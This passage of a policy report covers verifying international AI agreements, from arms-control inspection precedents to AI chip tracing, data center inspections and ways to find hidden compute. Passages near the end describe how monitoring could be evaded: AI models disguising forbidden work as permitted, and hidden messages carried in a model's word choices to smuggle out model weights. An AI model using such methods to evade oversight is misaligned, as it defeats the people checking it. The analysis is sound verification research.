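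Neither report named a culprit, because the teams were on technical assistance visits and had no mandate for attribution. Ukraine could request attribution separately under a 2018 decision by OPCW members. Even then, investigators would have to connect a gas grenade found in a trench to the unit that dropped it, and the best evidence would be in Russian depots and military records. Chemical analysis would probably help less than it did with the Syrian sarin, because many countries make CS.

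A member could also request a challenge inspection of a Russian depot, at the risk of Russian retaliation in kind.

Russia did face political consequences. In November 2023 it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council, where no country has a permanent seat. The following year, the United States made its own finding and imposed sanctions. Neither step required the OPCW to say who had used the gas, and neither got inspectors into Russia.

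### Living at each other's factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union allowed much closer inspection when each could inspect the other. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, they agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They relied on mutual inspection, with each country sending its own officials to the other's sites instead of using an international body.

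One difficulty was a Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. It had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so satellite images could not reliably show which missile was leaving the factory. The treaty therefore let up to thirty American inspectors live beside the plant and check what came out.

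In return, the Soviet Union chose a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, it was the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. The plant was also privately owned, which makes it a useful precedent for data centers.

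The first 22 Soviet inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988 and started work three days later. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, they worked in 24-hour shifts, watched every vehicle that left and patrolled the two-mile fence at random times. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile stage had to stop at a special inspection area. Inspectors then measured the cargo with a tape and rod to see whether it was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, the size of the Pershing II's first stage.

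This rule protected the company's secrets well, because inspectors had no reason to look at anything smaller or to go inside the factory. The same rule would not work for AI chips, which fit in a pocket.

At Votkinsk, the Americans installed cameras, traffic gates and infrared sensors that measured the outlines of trucks and railcars. Most of the staff, who included technicians, linguists and cooks, worked for a contractor, Hughes. The most important device, an imaging system for looking inside closed railcars, was still not working after a year, and the US government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until the system worked.

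Almost every right in the treaty was reciprocal, so each side had reason to treat the other's inspectors well. When they were home, the American commanders at Votkinsk often flew to Utah to see how the Soviet team was getting on. A joint commission in Geneva dealt with disputes, many of them about the two factory gates.

Each side could also make a fixed number of short-notice inspections at other sites. The later New START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, had inspection quotas too.

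| Treaty and period | Short-notice inspections each side could make per year |
|---|---|
| INF, first three years | 20 |
| INF, next five years | 15 |
| INF, last five years of inspections | 10 |
| New START | 18 |

The two countries had destroyed all the missiles by 1 June 1991, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Inspectors stayed at both factories until 31 May 2001, when their treaty rights expired, according to the US defense agency DTRA. The ban itself had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in August 2019. INF inspections had ended eighteen years earlier, so neither side could use them to settle the dispute.

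### Counting warheads under New START

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side gave the other a database of its forces and notified it of any changes. Every missile had its own identifying number. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so that American satellites could follow it.

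The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that ten of the 18 inspections a year could be at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. In a typical visit to a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained clear.

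Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose one side had secretly put an extra warhead on a tenth of its missiles. If the inspectors' choices were effectively random, the chance that ten picks would include at least one of those missiles would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent

If only one missile in fifty had an extra warhead, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. Inspectors could therefore expect to catch large-scale cheating within a year or two, but they might miss a few extra warheads for much longer. Those few would also matter less militarily.

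The same method could check a declaration of AI chips. Inspectors could choose a few racks at random and count the chips in them while a cover hid the rest of the equipment. This would check how many chips there were but not what they were used for. New START inspectors never had to establish how weapons were used, because the treaty limited only how many each side had.

In the treaty's first year, each country made all 18 of its permitted inspections, and the two exchanged about 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*.

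### How the inspections stopped

The two sides agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended them, citing Western travel restrictions. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and notifications and barring Russian inspectors.

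The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that the United States still had high confidence that Russia engaged in no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the 1,550-warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it for part of the year, so the United States could not determine whether Russia had kept to it.

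American analysts had to rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. These can find silos and submarines but are much less useful for counting the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. The State Department concedes that inspections would not have removed all doubt about the total either. But inspections would have given the department a Russian declaration to test, and made a false declaration riskier.

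Mutual inspection depended on both governments wanting it to continue. When Russia stopped, there was no independent inspectorate to keep working or to report the breach to a board. The treaty's joint commission could not help, because Russia refused to meet. An international body might also have been kept out of Russian bases after 2022, as the IAEA's experience in Iran suggests, but it would still have had its files and staff.

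### What 99 mechanisms can show

Mutual inspection is the usual choice when an agreement has only two parties. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, in Sweden, keeps a database with 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, from arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. Two teams analyzed it in April 2026. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that 95 percent of the mechanisms in two-party agreements used mutual inspection. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

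| Type of agreement | Mutual inspection | International body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| More than two parties | 20 | 18 | 38 |

The other team, Andersson Sundén and colleagues, explain the difference by arguing that two countries can manage inspections of each other, but hundreds could not easily coordinate them. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Governments seem to prefer a neutral inspector when one accuses another.

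The data also contain ten promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means and seven bans on hiding things from them. All seventeen are in two-party agreements. An AI agreement between the United States and China could copy these clauses to protect satellite monitoring of data centers.

The sample is too small to support precise claims. Nine out of thirteen is 69 percent, but if those thirteen were a random sample of a larger group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 87 percent. They are not a random sample, and the 99 mechanisms are not independent, because several come from the same treaty and American and Russian negotiators reused old provisions, as they did when New START took over parts of an earlier treaty. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, without explaining the difference. This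 doesn't affect the percentages, since both teams use the same 99 mechanisms, but it leaves some doubt about how they grouped the treaties.

More importantly, the data cover the rules governments agreed to, not how well those rules worked. The OPCW's treaty, for example, allows challenge inspections, but no member has ever requested one. The database also ends in 2015, before mutual inspections under New START broke down. It is good evidence that a two-party agreement on AI would probably start with mutual inspections, but not that they would last.

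### China and the end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification, but that the United States never formally answered. President Donald Trump said he wanted a better treaty instead. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

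Trump wants China to join any new agreement. He called for three-way talks during President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). China declines, saying its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. NTI's *The End of New START* puts the American estimate of China's arsenal in the low 600s and notes that China has never joined an agreement limiting strategic nuclear weapons.

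This is a serious problem for AI, because the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, have never inspected each other's nuclear forces. American and Soviet officials negotiated over strategic weapons for almost two decades before they let inspectors live at each other's factories. China has a voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA and receives OPCW inspectors at its chemical plants, so it may find an international team easier to accept than an American one. Its objection to nuclear limits might also be weaker for AI, where it is one of the two leading powers.

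Other disputes could still disrupt AI talks. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia likewise refuses to separate arms control from the rest of its relations with Washington.

The Federation considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory any time soon. One of its analysts and the Princeton researcher Igor Morić have proposed "Cooperative Technical Means" instead. Countries would agree to let one another use national or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and track bombers. Satellites could watch large data centers in the same way but could not count the chips inside.

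## Tracing AI chips without a right of entry

Invoices, shipping papers and customs entries record much of an AI chip's journey to a data center. A sanctions panel could follow those records without entering any building, much as the North Korea panel followed ships and bank accounts. The UN has no sanctions regime specifically for AI chips, although the Security Council's 2017 ban on selling North Korea machinery and electrical equipment covers them. The best evidence of how well a panel could trace chips therefore comes from the United States, which has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022.

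Smugglers have evaded those restrictions. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The true number could be very different, because such estimates depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

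### From designer to buyer

Nvidia designs its chips, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes them on silicon wafers. A packager joins the finished chips to memory, and a server maker installs them, often eight to a server. The server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the buyer, and each sale is another opportunity for smuggling.

| Step | Most useful record | Who holds it | Could an outside team get it? |
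|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Orders and sales | Nvidia or a competitor | If the company agrees or its government insists |
| Foundry | Wafers made for each customer | TSMC or another foundry | If the company agrees or its government insists |
| Packager | Numbers of good and rejected chips | The packaging company | If the company agrees or its government insists |
| Server maker | Serial numbers and the first buyer of each server | Companies such as Supermicro and Gigabyte | Sometimes, after a smuggled server turns up |
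| Distributor or reseller | Invoices, shipping papers and customs entries | The seller, freight companies and customs offices | Customs entries in some countries, the rest on request |
| Buyer | Delivery receipts and equipment inventories | The data center's owner | If the owner agrees, though some public bodies publish contracts |

The packager's figures would be a good starting point, because a team could compare the number of working chips with the number sold, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than hunting for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. The team would still have to account for millions of chips, and it would miss any that a country makes for itself. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification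 methods for international AI agreements*, list domestic production as a way to evade customs analysis.

A UN panel would have an extra problem at the foundry because Taiwan is not a UN member, and China, which claims the island, would probably object if the panel dealt directly with Taiwan's government.

A server maker's records can show who first bought a server, but not necessarily who smuggled it. After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said it had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). To find out who sent it on to China, investigators would need the records of companies in Malaysia.

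### What open records reveal

C4ADS, a nonprofit research group in Washington, has already done much of what a panel on AI chips would do. For *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), it searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registries. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials.

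Those 56 chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips, so C4ADS traced roughly 500 in all, or about 0.1 percent of the 450,000 in the estimate that Tavenner cites. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period, but that does not explain so large a gap. Kondi acknowledges that the findings almost certainly understate the problem, since the team could count only chips named in the documents.

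The records were more useful for identifying companies. C4ADS examined the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found owners who may have ties to China. A UN panel would do this kind of work well and could also ask governments for bank and company records that a private group can't get.

### Fake servers and false buyers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* puts their value at $2.5 billion. The servers allegedly went through Taiwan to another company, which had them repackaged for China. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

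According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, the alleged smugglers diverted about $510 million of servers in three weeks of April and May 2025. At $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be more than 14,000 chips. A panel that reported twice a year would have described the scheme long after the servers were gone.

Prosecutors also allege that when Supermicro's compliance team planned a visit, the group filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive it. Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance footage, now part of the evidence against the group, shows one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they put on the dummies. The same dummies allegedly fooled a later audit by the US Department of Commerce. A right of entry would have helped only if inspectors had also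 tested the machines, because the number of boxes and their labels would have appeared correct.

The Megaspeed investigation began with data rather than a visit to the company. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive.

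Megaspeed had reportedly acquired more than 136,000 chips since 2023, in hardware worth $4.6–4.8 billion (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*). Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, writes that the company reportedly passed chips on to undetermined locations, probably including China. The joint statement, dated 16 November 2026, announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company says it cooperated with the inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). Sales records were enough to identify a very large buyer, but seventeen months after the visit there was still no public account of where all its chips had gone.

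In a smaller case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. They allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers, so a panel that relied on the invoices would have recorded an ordinary sale to Thailand.

### What the United States checks now

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls. Tavenner lists BIS's main sources of information as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, confessions by companies and end-use checks abroad. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

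American agents have no general right to enter a company's premises in another country, so they depend on that country's government, as they did in Singapore. BIS is also short of people and money, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". But the United States has leverage that a UN panel would lack, because it can refuse to let a country or company buy more chips.

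US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report smuggling (Sen. Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). Insiders could be especially valuable because they may know which documents are false.

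A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Sales to qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt, but exporters must report them. BIS will therefore have a record of many sales before the chips leave, including sales to countries that smugglers have used.

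The same rule covers chips that never enter China. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data center anywhere will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Shipping papers can't show who rents a chip over the internet, so investigators enforcing this part of the rule would need the data center's customer contracts and payment records, though some customers might use front companies.

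### Checking a chip's location remotely

Several researchers and members of Congress want AI chips to have features that help verify their location. In the most promising method, a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

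A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't easily pass for a near one. The method gives only an approximate location. A 400-kilometre circle around Singapore also takes in parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, and a slow reply may come from a poor connection. Even so, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as precise enough for export controls and much harder to fake than GPS.

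The main weakness of checking a chip's location remotely is the secret digital key that each chip uses to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, for example by having a computer in Singapore answer for it. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Investigators would notice that it had stopped responding but would not know where it had gone.

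*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares timed signals with physical inspections, mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. Only timed signals and physical inspections met its standards. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. They still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results, and warn that the limits of remote checks have received too little attention.

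A remote check is useful only if someone knows where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends making one organization responsible for a registry of these locations, even when a chip changes hands several times, and having an independent operator run the servers. The organization could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The choice would be harder under an international agreement, because China would be unlikely to trust a registry run by the US government, and other countries might not want Washington to know where their computing power is.

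American law does not yet require any of this, but the Chip Security Act would. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By mid-November Congress was considering whether to include it in the annual defense bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, which could be periodic on-site audits instead of a remote check. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so owners might have time to hide a violation.

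Chip-tracking technology is further along than the law. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

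### An example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a server maker sells 1,250 servers containing 10,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller says they are all for a local data center but secretly sends 125 of the servers, containing 1,000 chips, to Shenzhen.

Trade records would show the date and price of the original sale and the reseller's name. They might also reveal the second shipment if the reseller declared it honestly or a customs officer opened the crates. If the papers described the servers as ordinary office computers, the records would probably not reveal it. At $30,000 per chip, the missing chips would be worth $30 million, more than twice the value of all the shipments that C4ADS found.

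If the chips supported remote checks, the 1,000 in Shenzhen would either answer too slowly or not at all. If the smugglers disconnected them, and 3 percent of the 9,000 chips still in Singapore were also silent because they were in storage or under repair, investigators would see 1,270 silent chips and could not tell which 270 had an innocent explanation. They would know that something might be wrong, but not who had moved the chips or what the rest were computing. If the smugglers had extracted the chips' keys, all 1,000 might appear to be in Singapore.

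Visitors to the data center could pick 40 of the 1,250 servers at random and ask to see them. If a tenth of the servers were gone, they would have about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing. But they might not notice dummies with the right stickers in the racks unless they tested the machines. Even a perfect count would apply only to that day, since the reseller could move more servers the next week.

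A panel could probably get some of the trade records. It could get the location data only if the registry's operator shared it, and it could visit the data center only if Singapore and the owner agreed. It might persuade Singapore, which worked with American agents on the Megaspeed case. It would be much less likely to succeed in following the missing servers to Shenzhen.

### Questions a panel could answer

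Where companies and governments shared their records, a sanctions panel on AI chips could establish with reasonable confidence who sold what to whom. It could show that several buyers had the same owner, or that a reseller had no data center large enough for its orders. Publishing these findings could matter even if the panel could not punish anyone. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the Commerce Department asked for its records, well before any court had considered the case. However, a request from a UN panel would carry less weight than one from the government that licenses Nvidia's exports.

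The panel could not establish whether the chips were still at the declared address or whether anyone was using them. A reliable registry with remote checks would help show where chips are, but not how they are used. As Tech Policy Press points out, a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's location would be the same in both cases, and all the documents from the original sale might be too.

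## Inspecting AI data centers

Inspectors would have to enter a data center and take measurements to find out what its AI chips are computing, because a chip training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions. Counting the chips is easier, and inspectors could start almost immediately, according to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide from the research institute that published Scher and Thiergart's report. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on what data centers compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

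### The first visit

If a company declared a data center with 100,000 AI chips, inspectors would start with the building plans, as the IAEA does at a plutonium plant, and would ideally see the site during construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests looking for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, which would make later power readings too low.

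Inspectors would then take the owner's list of chips, with serial numbers and positions, and check a random sample in person. After the Supermicro case, they would want to test each selected machine instead of trusting its label. Baker and colleagues also suggest giving chips identifiers that are hard to fake.

The owner's list of chips would change every day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day, and technicians would have to replace some of the chips. Even an honest owner's list would often be slightly wrong, so inspectors would need repair records to tell a broken chip from a stolen one.

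Between visits, seals on the servers and cameras in the halls would show whether anyone had opened or removed equipment. Data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would want their own, in casings that reveal tampering. Someone would also have to watch the gates and, because chips are small, search people as well as trucks. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centers to make the monitoring manageable. Companies could still own their chips and use them remotely.

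*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes two ways to reduce travel. An auditor could tell staff where to point the camera during a live video tour, or the owner could be required to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. Neither method met CSET's standards.

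### How many chips to check

Inspectors would not have to test all 100,000 chips. If a share *p* of the declared chips is missing and they check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, which is 1,000 chips, 299 checks give a 95 percent chance:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95 percent

If only 100 of 100,000 chips are missing, or 0.1 percent, inspectors need about 2,995 random checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. That figure is slightly high because it assumes inspectors might check the same chip twice. If they never repeat a chip, about 2,950 checks are enough. If only one chip is missing, they would have to check 95,000 for the same chance.

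These figures apply when inspectors choose which chips to check and the owner can't fill a gap before they reach it. Inspectors might therefore forbid anyone to move chips during the visit. The figures also depend on every check being correct. If a dummy fooled inspectors half the time, they would need 598 checks instead of 299.

The chance of finding a gap also depends on how inspectors pick the chips. Servers often hold eight chips, so inspectors could count nearly 300 by opening 37 servers. But if smugglers had taken whole servers, this would amount to only 37 independent checks, and the chance of finding a gap would fall to 31 percent.

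A sample of this kind can't reveal an undeclared site, because inspectors draw it from the owner's list of chips. Even testing all 100,000 chips on the list would not show whether the owner has others elsewhere.

### Accounting for computing time

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can check whether the declared work explains how long the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Electricity meters on the servers would show when the chips were active.

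Suppose 1,000 chips run for a day, which is 24,000 chip-hours. The owner declares work that would take 9,000 chip-hours at the chips' theoretical top speed. Training runs commonly reach about half that speed, so the work should take about 18,000 chip-hours. The other 6,000 could have gone to a secret project, or the declared work could have used all 24,000 because inefficient software ran the chips at 37.5 percent of top speed.

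An owner could exploit this uncertainty by declaring inefficient code and secretly running a more efficient version, which would free chips for other work. Compute accounting could therefore rule out a large secret project but not a small one. The electricity meters exist, but methods for reliably estimating computation from their readings still need development.

Inspectors can also get clues about the type of work from power and network readings. Researchers have trained software to recognize workloads from such readings, but their tests didn't include anyone trying to fool it. In an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40 percent of a chip's capacity and answering users takes 20 percent. Someone could disguise training by running it at half speed, and a government might accept needing twice as much time or twice as many chips.

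They suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the owner's code so they can record the pattern of each permitted job and later check for departures from it. They think this could be ready in less than two years. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that users, or the AI models themselves, might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, much as people trick the safety filters on chatbots.

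### Slowing the connections between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate. During training, each group works on part of the data and must keep sharing updates to the model with the other groups, but a group that is answering users only has to receive and send text.

Scher and Thiergart worked out the difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on groups of 128 chips. In training, each group would have to send about 812 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds:

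812 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 131 GB per second

Answering users takes about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less than training. A data rate limit between the two would allow the model to answer questions but not to train.

A cheating owner could compress the updates and share them less often. Scher and Thiergart assume that each trick cuts the traffic a hundredfold, which would bring it down to about 13 megabytes per second. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which would still make training about 100 times slower. But loading the model onto the chips at that speed would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to lift the limit briefly from time to time.

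The limit shows only that the groups can't easily train one large model together. It does not stop anyone from misusing an existing model, and it would hamper services that generate images or video. An owner could evade it with a hidden cable or with new training methods that need less communication. The permitted connections would also let a model write training material for its successor, which may become a large part of building a model. Scher and Thiergart expect that manufacturers could adapt existing network equipment in under two years, but they offer their figures only as a demonstration.

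### Repeating samples of the work

Meters and speed limits can't show whether the owner trained the model it declared. To prove it did, the owner would save snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick two consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training between them on hardware they trust, and compare the result with the second snapshot. For a model already in use, they would regenerate a random sample of its answers.

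The formula for counting chips also applies to records of computing jobs. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are. But a secret job would have no record, so inspectors would also need compute accounting.

Owners could also forge records. Baker and colleagues describe how an owner might join pieces of two training runs, or submit code that copies in a finished model instead of training one. Inspectors could make this harder by requiring a random order for the training data and testing whether each snapshot of the model has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments.

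Even if no one has cheated, a rerun may not match the original exactly, because small rounding differences between computers can change the result. This problem is shrinking. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives identical results every time, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Trusted hardware is harder to arrange. A company will not hand its best model to foreign inspectors, and inspectors can't rely on the company's computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides would build and guard. The data's owner would first give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it won't match if anyone changes them. Later the owner would send the data to the neutral center, where computers would check them against the code, run the tests and release only the result. Scher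 and Thiergart warn that both sides might need years of collaboration before they trusted the center's chips.

### Devices on the cables

Inspectors would also need to know that the owner had calculated the codes from its real traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for this. It would sit on the cables between the data center and the outside world and compute a code for all traffic passing through. It would split the light in the optical fibre that carries the codes, so both sides would receive them. The owner could confirm that inspectors were getting only codes, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device would also overwrite the parts of each message where someone could hide information, and send messages on a fixed schedule because their timing could carry a signal.

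The device can't prevent a secret computation inside the building, but it could make it hard to get the results out unrecorded. One large leak remains. An AI model has some freedom in choosing its words, and an owner could use those choices to hide a message. Even after checks, this could carry about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be:

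200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the owner controls every answer, and exactly repeatable computations would reduce the rate. The team has run a software simulation but has not yet demonstrated the hardware. It expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

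Another proposal is to seal each AI chip and a small secure processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record what was in the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip could communicate with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to three years. Harack and colleagues think some monitoring devices separate from the AI chip could be ready after several months of focused work. The longer estimate seems safer because rival governments would want to search every design for hidden functions.

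Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can run an agreed program on secret data and sign the result. It would be the quickest option if it were secure, but Baker and colleagues cite a report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD. A government trying to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings and could spend years looking for others.

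### Finding undeclared data centers

All these methods start from a declared site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous AI comes to require fewer chips. The paper compares sites by how many Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, each could hold.

| Number of chips | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Prospects for satellite detection |
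|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, unusual on a small building | Good, unless the owner disguises the site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Almost none |

The evidence on satellites comes from one study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognize data centers in images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to set a precise limit. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to disguise these buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be hard to hide.

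Electricity records could reveal some of the sites that satellites miss, because a data center uses nearly as much power at night as during the day, but so do cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about as much power as 5,500 American homes, according to Scher and Thiergart, and a government could supply that from its own generators instead of the grid. A cheating government could also withhold the electricity company's records from inspectors.

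Suppliers' records can show how many chips are left to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite this work, think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden site could then hold at most about a million chips, which is still ten times the size of the data center in the example above. Makers of cooling systems and other specialized equipment might also notice a customer with no declared data center.

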